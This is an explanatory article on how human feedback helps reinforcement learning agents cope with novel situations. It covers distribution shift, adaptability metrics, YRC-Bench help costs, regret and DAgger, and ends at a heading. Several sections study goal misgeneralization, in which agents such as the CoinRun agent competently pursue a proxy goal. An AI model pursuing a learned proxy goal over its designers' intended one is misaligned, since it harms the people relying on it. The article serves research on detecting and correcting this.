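# How human feedback helps reinforcement learning agents handle novel and out-of-distribution situations

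## What goes wrong when a trained agent meets a new situation?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Such agents have mastered Atari games and StarCraft II, controlled the plasma in fusion experiments and steered balloons through the stratosphere. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the best-known successes mostly come from fields with very accurate simulators, and that agents typically fail to transfer even to settings slightly different from the one they trained in. Human feedback is one way to close this gap, because a person who corrects an agent, takes over from it, judges its behaviour or answers its questions supplies information that training left out. Which information the agent lacks depends on what has changed, and situations can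 be new in several quite different ways.

### The basic concepts

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate their account with a household robot that has learned in general environments and must now work in the home of new owners. At every moment the robot is in some state: where its arm is, where the mugs are, whether a door stands open. It picks an action, such as turning a joint or setting down a plate. The world then passes into a new state, and the robot receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the robot chooses an action in each state. A Markov decision process gathers the fixed parts of this picture:

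$$M = (S, A, T, R, \rho)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R$ the reward function and $\rho$ the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

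*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the traditional reinforcement learning problem assumes identical training and testing environments. In practice they can't be identical. People won't let a robot break dishes in a real kitchen while it learns, so it must first learn in a simulator or from recorded data, and neither matches the kitchen exactly. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. A situation that was absent from training, or very rare in it, is out-of-distribution (OOD).

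### Three kinds of shift

Suppose the robot learned to clear a table by imitating recordings of a careful person. It grips a mug slightly too high and the mug tilts. The careful person never tilted a mug, so the recordings don't show what to do next, and the robot's next movement is a poorer guess than the last. This is self-induced shift, usually called covariate shift, in which the agent's own errors carry it into states it never saw in training. The kitchen, $T$ and $R$ stay the same, and only the states the robot visits change. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a feedback loop in which each error makes the next more likely, so that total error can grow with the square of the task's length. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that flaws in the demonstrations can start the same drift, even in a learner that copies them perfectly.

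Suppose the robot makes no such slips, but the new home has cupboards with push latches. Pulling the door, which always worked before, does nothing. This is novelty in the environment, where the objects or rules differ from those in training and $T$ is no longer the function the robot learned to exploit. Some novelty changes only how things look. Under a coloured lamp, every mug behaves as it always did, but the camera image is unlike any the policy has processed.

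In the third case, the robot can handle everything in the kitchen but does the wrong thing with it. The training reward $R$ may be out of date, for example if it favoured cupboards and the new owners keep their mugs on an open shelf. Or the robot may have learned the wrong goal. Suppose the designers rewarded it for putting mugs with the other mugs, and in every training kitchen the mugs were above the sink. A robot that learned "put mugs above the sink" would have earned full reward, and its error would show only in a home where the mugs are somewhere else, such as by the door. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations because that goal matched the right one during training. A change of goal also counts as novelty in the wide sense, but teaching the robot about latches will not fix it.

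The three kinds often occur together. A robot that tugs at a push latch may wrench its arm into a position it has never been in, so that novelty leads to self-induced shift. A person who then shows it how to recover from that position teaches it nothing about latches. Similarly, if an agent learns to recover from its own mistakes in a simulator that never changes, that is no evidence that it could cope with new objects or a new goal. Biedenkapp proposes a related division, between factors that the environment imposes and factors that the agent's behaviour drives, but his agent-driven factors include some that involve no error, such as a battery running down.

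### The CoinRun agent

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 procedurally generated levels, all with the coin against a wall at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

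The reward function was correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and "go right" is apparently easier to learn. To check which proxy the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time. The critic, a second network trained to predict future reward, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, whether or not a coin was there. One training run had thus produced two different wrong goals, going right in the agent and reaching the wall in the critic.

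An agent that simply runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so how often it gets the coin is poor evidence of its goal. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference could come from skill at avoiding lava and monsters, and the standard agent ran straight past the coins it missed.

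Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or flails. Their formal test compares whether an agent's path is better explained by a program optimizing some reward or by an unoptimized device that follows fixed responses. If the agent earns low reward and the first explanation fits better, the failure is goal misgeneralization. On paths constructed for a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability that a walker heading for the old goal position was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for one that wandered until it struck a memorized route. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice researchers judge by watching the agent. The difference matters because a robot that freezes in an unfamiliar kitchen does less damage than one that efficiently carries out the wrong plan.

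### Why more varied training helps, and where it stops

Training on more kinds of situation works if the variety is of the right sort. The 100,000 CoinRun levels differed in layout, so the agent learned to run and jump anywhere, but it did not need to look for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar effect from a milder change. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

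An agent can learn a proxy goal instead of the right one even when some training levels distinguish the two, if those levels are too rare. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour. A policy that follows the proxy loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Real training stops with an average return some $\varepsilon$ below the best possible, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can end with the proxy policy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* and test it in three grid-world games. In two of the games, ordinary training on randomized levels kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In the third, the threshold was about 1%, so the share needed evidently depends on the task.

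Their alternative is to let an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. Rare but revealing levels then come up much more often, and a share of 1% was enough in one of the games that had needed 10%. The guarantee holds for an ideal version of the method, but the real adversary had to find revealing levels before it could repeat them. In the most complex game, its most flexible form did worse than plain randomization when it had to estimate the best score from experience. The method also needs a reward signal that is correct in the odd cases designers tend to overlook.

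Training on varied environments has drawbacks too. Biedenkapp observes that an agent trained across many environments that it cannot tell apart learns what works on average, and is often mediocre in each. In extreme cases, no single policy can succeed. If half of all households want mugs on the left and half on the right, and the robot cannot observe which kind of household it is in, more training will not help. Training for the worst case instead makes agents overcautious. No amount of data can close some gaps between training and a new situation. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has learned long division and now has to navigate. According to *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), generalization without further practice is impossible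 when an agent has only a few training environments and no prior knowledge about how others are built.

Recent results also suggest that varied training brings large but limited gains. The drone policy in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) flew unseen racetracks at high speed, in simulation and on real hardware, without being adjusted for each track. This is an impressive result for varied training, although the policy was tested only on racetracks and its goal stayed the same. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) changed only the look of a platform game. For a standard agent, new backgrounds cut the average success rate from 0.90 to 0.42, and colour and image filters cut it from 0.83 to 0.11. These figures overstate the agent's performance because they use its best score from any point in training. Training on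 more background colours made the drop much smaller. On the same purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, success fell by 98.9% for agents trained only on black and by 18.8% for agents trained on red, green and blue.

Agents built on large language models, which act by reading and writing text, start with far broader knowledge, and most of those in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) carried some skill from one training environment to others. But training in one environment can also make an agent worse in another. After training on BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks in a grid world, models with seven billion parameters dropped from 28.59 to 10.25 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), adding a little irrelevant content to the agent's observations during training consistently made it more robust in other domains.

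The best current evidence on which goals agents learn comes from toy mazes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach either one object or, in two stages, one object and then another. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in 276 test environments. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it is hard to guess in advance which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training survived the second. If that holds for larger systems, a robot that has learned where its new owners keep their mugs may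 still tend to go to the cupboard it was first trained to use.

### What a person can supply

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their method may need other assumptions when every situation available before deployment fits both the right goal and the wrong one, and they point to agents that ask an expert. A person can provide knowledge from outside the training distribution in several forms, and the choice of form matters a good deal for an agent in an unfamiliar situation. Metz and colleagues, who surveyed 141 papers on human feedback, criticize current practice for relying heavily on one form, the comparison of two outputs.

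| Form of feedback | What the person does | What the person must know | Shift it can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective labels | Names the action they would have taken in a state the agent reached | The right action, even in awkward states that a competent person would avoid | Chiefly self-induced shift; novelty if the person already understands the new environment |
| Interventions | Takes control for a while, then hands it back | When things are going wrong, and how to steer out in time | Self-induced shift; novelty that the person notices early enough |
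| Evaluative feedback | Approves or disapproves of what the agent did | Whether the behaviour was good, not how to do better | A changed goal; other shifts slowly, since the agent must find the better action itself |
| Preference comparisons | Chooses the better of two pieces of behaviour | Which result is preferable | A changed or wrongly learned goal, if the two examples differ in the respect that matters |
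| Explanations | States what matters in the situation, and why | The reason behind the right choice, in terms the agent can use | A wrongly learned goal; novelty whose workings the person can describe |
| Answers to help requests | Gives an action or takes control when the agent asks | The right action in the new situation, at short notice | All three, if the agent notices that it needs help |

Judging an outcome takes little knowledge. An owner who could not program a robot, or even work the push latch, can still say that the mugs ended up in the wrong place. But that judgement contains no information about how to open the cupboard. Labels, interventions and answers do, so the person giving them must know how. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, gave a CoinRun agent a helper that was a program trained on levels with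 moved coins, so it had already practised the situation that was new to the agent. The owner of a new home may not have had comparable practice.

More feedback does not always provide more information. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for a training environment in which two goals lead to the same behaviour, and proves that training there may result in goal misgeneralization. The same reasoning applies to a person's corrections. If the mugs are kept above the sink in every training kitchen, the robot cannot learn from a thousand labels whether its goal involves the mugs or the sink. It might learn this from one label in a kitchen where the mugs are kept by the door, or from a sentence of explanation if it can connect the words to what it sees.

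## How is adaptability defined and measured?

Suppose the household robot has been in its new home for a month and now succeeds at 90% of its attempts to fetch a mug from a cupboard. The robot may have opened the push latches easily from the start, it may have failed hundreds of times before it mastered them, or its owner may have guided its arm. The success rate would be the same in each case, so researchers also measure how much performance an agent loses when something changes, and how quickly and fully it recovers. When people help, researchers must also count their effort. Adaptability combines all of these measures, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

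### What counts as a change

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between tolerating a novel disturbance, detecting that something is novel, and adapting to it. For example, a robot that already bumps every door before pulling will open push latches without noticing that they are new. One that stops and calls its owner has detected the change but has not adapted to it. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) points out that an agent may adapt without explicitly detecting a change, by continuing to learn. It also separates adaptation, a lasting change in behaviour, from robustness, which an agent gains beforehand by training on more varied situations. The drop in performance after a change mainly reflects robustness, and the recovery reflects adaptation.

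Whether a change is novel depends on the agent, so a change that is a hard test for one agent may not test another. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a software platform for introducing changes into grid worlds, defines an aspect of the world as novel for an agent if the agent has not experienced it or cannot derive it from what it knows. If someone mirrors the layout of a room, a robot that memorized the old layout faces a novelty, while one that steers by measuring distances to nearby objects may not. Some novelties are also irrelevant to the agent, such as a change in the height of a lamp for a robot vacuum cleaner.

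How the change affects the best solution also matters. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a similar toolkit, calls a change a barrier if it makes the best solution longer, a shortcut if it makes it shorter, and a delta if the length stays the same. For example, a door that needed one key might now need two (a barrier), none (a shortcut) or a different one (a delta). After a barrier, even a perfect agent may score lower than before, so its old score is an unfair target. After a shortcut, the old routine still works, so the success rate may not change even if the agent keeps fetching a key for an unlocked door.

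NovGrid keeps the agent's goal and the reward for reaching it fixed, so good results there are evidence that an agent can handle changes in $T$, the environment's behaviour, but they don't show whether it can handle a change in $R$, the reward. The choice of success measure matters just as much. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would have scored very well if the researchers had counted levels finished instead of coins collected.

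### The curve before and after a change

Goel and colleagues train the agent in an unchanged environment, introduce the novelty, let the agent practise, and test it again. Throughout, they record the success rate $S = s/n$, where $s$ is the number of successes in $n$ episodes, or attempts at the task. When $S$ is plotted against time, the curve typically stays level, falls sharply when the novelty is introduced, rises as the agent learns, and levels off again, perhaps at a different height.

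Goel and colleagues take five measures from this curve. Pre-novelty asymptotic performance, $S_{\text{pre}}$, is the success rate at which the agent settles before the change. Novelty impact is the immediate drop, where $S_0$ is the success rate just after the change and before any further learning:

$$I_{\text{novelty}} = S_{\text{pre}} - S_0$$

Time to adapt, $T_{\text{adapt}}$, is the experience or computing time the agent needs before its performance settles again. Asymptotic adaptation performance, $S_{\text{post}}$, is the success rate at which it then settles. Post-adaptation efficiency compares the average time the agent takes to complete the task before the change and after adapting to it:

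$$\Delta t = t_{\text{post}} - t_{\text{pre}}$$

A negative value means that the agent has become faster, for example by finding a shortcut. The paper's formula has the subtraction in the opposite order, but in its results, lower values are better and beneficial changes have negative values, which fits the order used here.

NovGrid has four measures of adaptability. Resilience is $S_0 - S_{\text{random}}$, the amount by which the trained agent outperforms a random agent in the changed environment before either has learned anything there. Asymptotic adaptive performance is the trained agent's final performance relative to the random agent's. Adaptive efficiency is the number of interactions needed to reach that final performance, so lower is better. One-shot adaptive performance is the agent's score after a single episode in the changed environment. Balloch and colleagues measure performance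 by reward, but the same subtractions work with success rates.

An invented example shows how the measures fit together. The robot succeeds in 95% of episodes in its old kitchen and in 20% just after the move. It reaches 90% after 400 episodes of practising alone, or after 60 episodes with 25 corrections from its owner. A random agent succeeds in 5% of episodes. A successful episode took the robot 30 steps before the move and takes 36 after adaptation.

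| Measure | Calculation | Alone | With 25 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-novelty asymptotic performance | Settled rate before the move | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Novelty impact | 0.95 − 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Time to adapt, or adaptive efficiency | Episodes until the rate settles | 400 | 60 |
| Asymptotic adaptation performance | Settled rate after the move | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Post-adaptation efficiency | 36 − 30 steps | 6 | 6 |
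| Resilience | 0.20 − 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | 0.90 − 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Only the time to adapt differs, and none of the measures includes the corrections, so judging whether the help was worthwhile means comparing the corrections with the successes they gained. If the success rate climbs in a straight line, the robot practising alone averages 0.40 below its old rate over 400 episodes, which amounts to 160 lost successes. With help, it loses 24 successes in the first 60 episodes and 17 in the next 340, where it stays 0.05 below its old rate. The corrections therefore gain 119 successes, or nearly five each. That is worthwhile if a correction takes ten seconds and a failure breaks a mug. If a correction takes several minutes and a failure does no harm, the owner may prefer to let the robot practise alone overnight.

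The robot must also reach the 90% on its own. If the owner corrects it mid-episode and the mug then arrives safely, counting that episode as a success credits the robot with the owner's skill, so a fair test uses separate episodes without help. Retesting the robot in the old kitchen is also useful. If the corrections have made it more reliable there too, some of them probably taught it to recover from its own slips, which addresses self-induced shift and would have helped even without new latches.

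### Where these measures can mislead

Both the drop and the recovery are estimated from a limited number of episodes. With 20 test episodes and a true success rate of 0.20, the standard error is about 0.09, so the measured rate could easily be 0.10 or 0.30. Running more episodes helps only if the agent does not learn during them, because otherwise the measured $S_0$ already includes some recovery. In long tasks, a random agent almost never succeeds, so the comparison with it that resilience relies on adds nothing to the raw score.

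Time to adapt depends on the rule for deciding that performance has settled. A researcher who sets the threshold at 85% will report a shorter time than one who sets it at 90%. Runs that never settle are a more serious problem. In one comparison of exploration methods, Balloch calculates adaptive efficiency only from runs that converged both before and after the change. If one method recovers in 400 episodes in all ten runs, and another recovers in 100 episodes in two runs but never recovers in the other eight, the second looks four times as fast on this measure. Balloch separately reports how often each method recovers, which readers need to know to interpret the speed.

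He also uses a transfer area under the curve, which adds the final reward on the old task to the area under the reward curve on the new one. It counts every run that learned the old task, including those that failed to adapt, so it avoids this selection effect. But an agent that was excellent before the change and poor after it can earn the same total as one that was mediocre before and recovered well.

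None of these measures shows what an agent has forgotten. Balloch and colleagues distinguish novelty adaptation, where researchers test the agent only in its current world, from continual learning, where they also test it on all earlier tasks. The robot might master push latches but lose the ability to pull open an ordinary door. This would matter a great deal in a home with both kinds of cupboard, but the robot would still get a perfect score on a test that used only push latches.

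Recovery from one novelty is also a poor predictor of recovery from the next. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the same learning method needed about 127,000 interactions to adapt to one change and about 702,000 to adapt to another. Human help adds to this uncertainty. Twenty-five corrections may teach a robot to push this particular latch or to try pushing whenever pulling fails, and its performance curve will look the same in either case until it encounters a sliding door. To show that an agent is adaptable in general, researchers need to test it on several unrelated changes, including some that nobody used to develop the method.

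### Counting the help

The simplest measure of human effort is the share of steps in which the agent asks for help, which Trinh and colleagues call the ask-for-help percentage. A robot that requests an action in 50 of 1,000 steps has a percentage of 5%. They deliberately left a penalty for asking out of the agent's reward, because how bad a request is compared with harm varies so much between people and applications. Instead they plot performance against the ask-for-help percentage, so readers can compare two methods at the same percentage. One method is clearly better if it performs better at every percentage. If the curves cross, readers can compare the areas under them, but the choice should depend on how much help is available.

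A request rate cannot show whether the agent asked at the right moments. A robot may ask for help ten times while crossing an empty floor but not at the cupboard, where it needs help. One way to isolate this judgement is to test an agent both with all the information it needs and with gaps that it must notice for itself. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, apply this idea to AI systems that write software. Leading models scored 75–89% with full information and 4–24% when they had to detect the ambiguity themselves. The gap suggests that the models failed to recognize when to ask, since they could do most of the work with full information.

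If the person decides when to step in, the corresponding measure is the intervention rate. This can mean the share of steps under human control or the number of takeovers per episode, hour or kilometre. One takeover of 50 steps and ten takeovers of five steps give the same share of human control, but with ten takeovers the person has to work out what is happening ten times. Neither version includes time spent watching. A supervisor who controls a robot for 2% of its steps may have to watch the other 98% in case something goes wrong, whereas a person who waits for help requests can do something else.

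A falling intervention rate, which researchers often treat as a sign of learning, is weak evidence by itself. Suppose an owner takes over 12 times in the first 100 episodes and four times in the next 100. The robot may have improved, but the owner may also have grown used to its clumsy grip, become bored, or learned that most near-misses end well. The second batch of tasks may also have been easier. Even a rate of zero could mean that the owner stopped watching. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can run unaided episodes of equal difficulty and score them by a fixed rule, or ask someone else to judge recordings from both periods in random order.

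### Putting a price on help

A combined score becomes possible once help has a price. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, introduce YRC-Bench, a set of tests in which an agent decides at every step whether to act itself or yield control to an expert. YRC stands for "yield and request control". They subtract a charge for the expert's help from the reward:

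$$r_t(\alpha) = R(s_t, a_t) - \mathbf{1}\{x_t = \text{expert}\}\,\alpha\,\bar R$$

Here $x_t$ is whichever of the two is in control at step $t$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the expert acts and 0 otherwise. The paper's equation leaves the indicator implicit, but duo-ai's *Problem setting*, the documentation of a software package for the same problem, includes it. Without it, an agent would be penalized for help that it never used. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, scales the penalty. $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step, which Danesh and colleagues calculate by running the expert alone in the test environment and dividing its mean return by its mean episode length. At $\alpha = 1$, an agent that hands over every step scores about zero, because the penalty at each step equals the expert's average reward.

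Suppose an expert earns 10 in an episode of 50 steps, so $\bar R = 10/50 = 0.2$. The agent alone earns 4. A mixed policy, in which the expert acts in 10 steps, earns 9. At $\alpha = 0.5$ each expert step costs 0.1, which gives the following scores:

| Policy | Reward before charges | Charge for help | Score at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Score at any $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 10 | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | 5 | $10 - 10\alpha$ |
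| Never ask | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Mixed | 9 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 8 | $9 - 2\alpha$ |

The ranking of the policies depends on $\alpha$, the penalty for asking. Always asking is best when $\alpha$ is below 0.125, and the mixed policy is best above that. Without the mixed policy, always asking would be better when $\alpha$ is below 0.6, and never asking would be better above that.

Since users will disagree about the right penalty for asking, Danesh and colleagues also calculate the area under the curve of score against $\alpha$. From 0 to 1, the areas in this example are 5, 4 and 8, the same as the scores at 0.5, because each score changes linearly with $\alpha$. In practice, they test a policy at six values of $\alpha$ from 1/6 to 1, with 1,600 episodes at each. To estimate the area's uncertainty, they recalculate it 1,000 times from random samples of 256 episodes per value. The area gives every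 value of $\alpha$ equal weight. In this example, always asking has a larger area than never asking, even though never asking scores higher when $\alpha$ is above 0.6.

The scale also limits how much help can cost. With $\alpha$ at most 1, a step of help never costs more than the expert's average reward per step, although an hour of a specialist's time may be worth far more than getting a kitchen tidied. If a task gives only penalties, such as −1 for every step until the mug is in place, then $\bar R$ is negative and the formula rewards the agent for asking. The duo-ai package avoids this problem by letting the user set the base charge directly. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed cost is a simplification, since the cost of real help often depends on the time and context.

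Even short interruptions can be disruptive, so duo-ai adds an optional penalty each time control passes between agent and expert. With a penalty of 0.1 per switch in the example, a mixed policy that uses its ten expert steps in one block in the middle of the episode switches twice and scores 7.8. If it spreads them over ten separate requests, it switches 20 times and scores 6. Without the penalty, both policies score 8.

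The YRC score also treats help as a recurring need, although some help reduces how much the agent needs later. An agent that needs ten expert steps in every episode will have used 1,000 after 100 episodes, while the robot in the earlier example used 25 corrections and then worked unaided. Over a single episode, the first agent may seem to need less help, so a fair comparison has to cover the agent's whole period of use. The journal version of the work, *YRC-Bench* by Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), focuses on YRC-0, a setting in which the agent has no contact with the expert during training. The score cannot guide training directly in this setting, because calculating it requires both the expert and the test environment.

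### Regret against the expert

Regret adds up an agent's losses over its whole period of use. Against an expert, it is the difference between what the expert would have earned in $T$ steps and what the agent did earn:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t^{e}, a_t^{e})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The superscript $e$ marks the states and actions of a run controlled entirely by the expert. In the example above, the agent that never asks loses 6 per episode, so its regret after 100 episodes is 600. The mixed policy's regret is 100. Ideally, the regret of an agent that learns from help grows more and more slowly. If the agent lost 6/k in the k-th episode (6, then 3, then 2), its regret after 100 episodes would be only about 31, and its average loss per episode would approach zero. The agent that always asks has zero regret, so regret should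 be reported together with the number of requests.

Regret has a different meaning in much of learning theory. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, for example, considers a learner that chooses among a fixed set of actions in each of $T$ rounds and may ask for the best action in at most $k$ of them. Its regret is the gap between its performance and that of the best single action in hindsight. This would be a weak benchmark for a robot, which cannot clear a table by repeating one movement. An agent could therefore have small regret by this measure and still perform much worse than an expert who responds to each state.

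Even when a robot is compared with an expert, its regret depends on where the comparison starts. The formula above gives the expert a separate run from the beginning, so if the robot drops a mug in the first minute, all the reward it can no longer get with that mug counts as regret. Another option is to measure how much worse the robot's next action is than the expert's at each state the robot reaches. Once the mug is broken, the expert could do no better than the robot, so this measure adds no further regret. It helps identify which decisions were wrong, but it can make an irreversible mistake look small. Both measures are also limited by the expert's ability. An owner who has never seen a push latch may get no reward from the cupboard, and a robot that fails in the same way will have no regret.

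## Why does it help to correct an agent on the situations its own mistakes create?

The simplest way to learn from an expert is to copy recordings of what the expert did, which is called behaviour cloning. The policy learns to predict the expert's action from the state, using ordinary supervised learning on recorded pairs of states and actions. If the actions are joint movements, training usually reduces the squared distance between predicted and recorded movements. If they are button presses, it raises the probability of the button the expert pressed. The method needs no reward function or trial and error. But the recordings contain only states that the expert reached, which leaves the policy open to self-induced shift.

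### How errors compound

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, so that lower is better, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the following bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved a year earlier:

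$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the policy can go wrong. With an average error rate of $\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps, the chance of leaving the expert's path at some point is at most $T\varepsilon$. The other factor comes from the number of steps a mistake can affect. Because $\varepsilon$ measures errors only in the expert's states, it doesn't limit how badly the policy behaves once it is off the path. The policy may then incur the maximum loss at every remaining step, and up to $T$ steps can remain.

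Real tasks often lead to fewer mistakes than the bound allows, but some come close to it. In an example cited by Ross and colleagues, a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It trains with the correct previous item as input, but in use it has only its own last prediction. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the program always had the correct previous item.

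### Labels for the learner's own states

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learner runs its current policy and records every state it reaches, including those its mistakes lead to.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
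4. The learner adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the researcher keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In step 3 the expert can correct the agent afterwards instead of steering it. The household robot tilts a mug, carries on and perhaps spills the tea, and the owner later labels the moment of the tilt "straighten the wrist". The next policy is then trained on an example with a tilted mug. Optionally, the expert can control a random share of the steps in early rounds, because the first policies are so poor that they reach states no later policy will visit.

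The guarantee improves because the learner now trains on the states where it will have to act. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. To see why, imagine a series of runs in which the learner controls the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $T$ steps, and the expert controls the rest. Each run hands one more step to the learner. This changes the cost only if the learner picks a different action from the expert, which happens with average probability $\varepsilon$, and the change is at most $u$ because the expert deals with what follows. Adding up $T$ such changes gives $uT\varepsilon$.

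With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the two bounds allow the following extra cost:

| Bound | $T = 100$ | $T = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, $T^2\varepsilon$ | 10 | 1,000 |
| DAgger with $u = 1$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| DAgger with $u = 10$ | 1 | 10 |
| DAgger with $u = T$ | 10 | 1,000 |

For a task of 100 steps where each mistake takes one step to repair, the bound falls from 10 to 0.1. For a task of 1,000 steps, the cloning bound equals the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing.

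The gain disappears when a mistake can't be undone, as the last row of the table shows. An expert can quickly straighten a tilted mug, so $u$ stays small however long the task is. If the mug falls and shatters, even a perfect expert can't put it on the shelf, and every remaining step may count as a loss, so $u$ grows with $T$ and the bound is again quadratic. Labels on the states after the fall are of little use, although labels on the states just before it may still help the robot avoid it. Settings with irreversible errors need other guarantees, such as those for agents that ask before they act.

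The comparison also makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, since the two values of $\varepsilon$ apply to different states. A policy may match the expert 99.9% of the time along the expert's smooth path and much less often in the states its own mistakes create. DAgger's theorem guarantees only that at least one policy in the sequence will do nearly as well, on its own states, as the best single policy could have done on all the states collected. If the learner's network cannot represent good behaviour in those states, $\varepsilon$ stays high. In the idealized analysis, the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, and the bound still includes a small constant. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, one that curves upward everywhere like a bowl, which neural networks don't have. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an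 Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, note that such methods have often worked well with neural networks anyway.

### Racing karts and Super Mario

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, including Super Tux Kart, a racing game. A person steered with a joystick, and the learner had to choose the steering from a small version of the game image. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. Each method trained for 20 rounds, with one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps because the person's laps were all very similar and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method that produces a random mixture of policies, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

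In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and the learner chose which of four buttons to press. Policies were scored by how far Mario travelled in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger reached 2,980 when the learner controlled every step after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert still took some steps, with a probability that halved each round. Cloning stagnated at a much lower level because its policy often walked up to an obstacle and stayed there. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings never showed Mario standing right against one. The DAgger learner also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert labelled those states and the learner learned to jump free.

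A third test was to read handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous letter as a clue. DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong letter changes just a small part of the next input, so DAgger had little self-induced shift to correct. The results fit the theory well, but they concern only self-induced shift. The kart raced on the track where it had trained, and the new Mario stages came from the same generator at the same difficulty. Only the kart experiment used a human expert.

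### Can cloning avoid the quadratic penalty?

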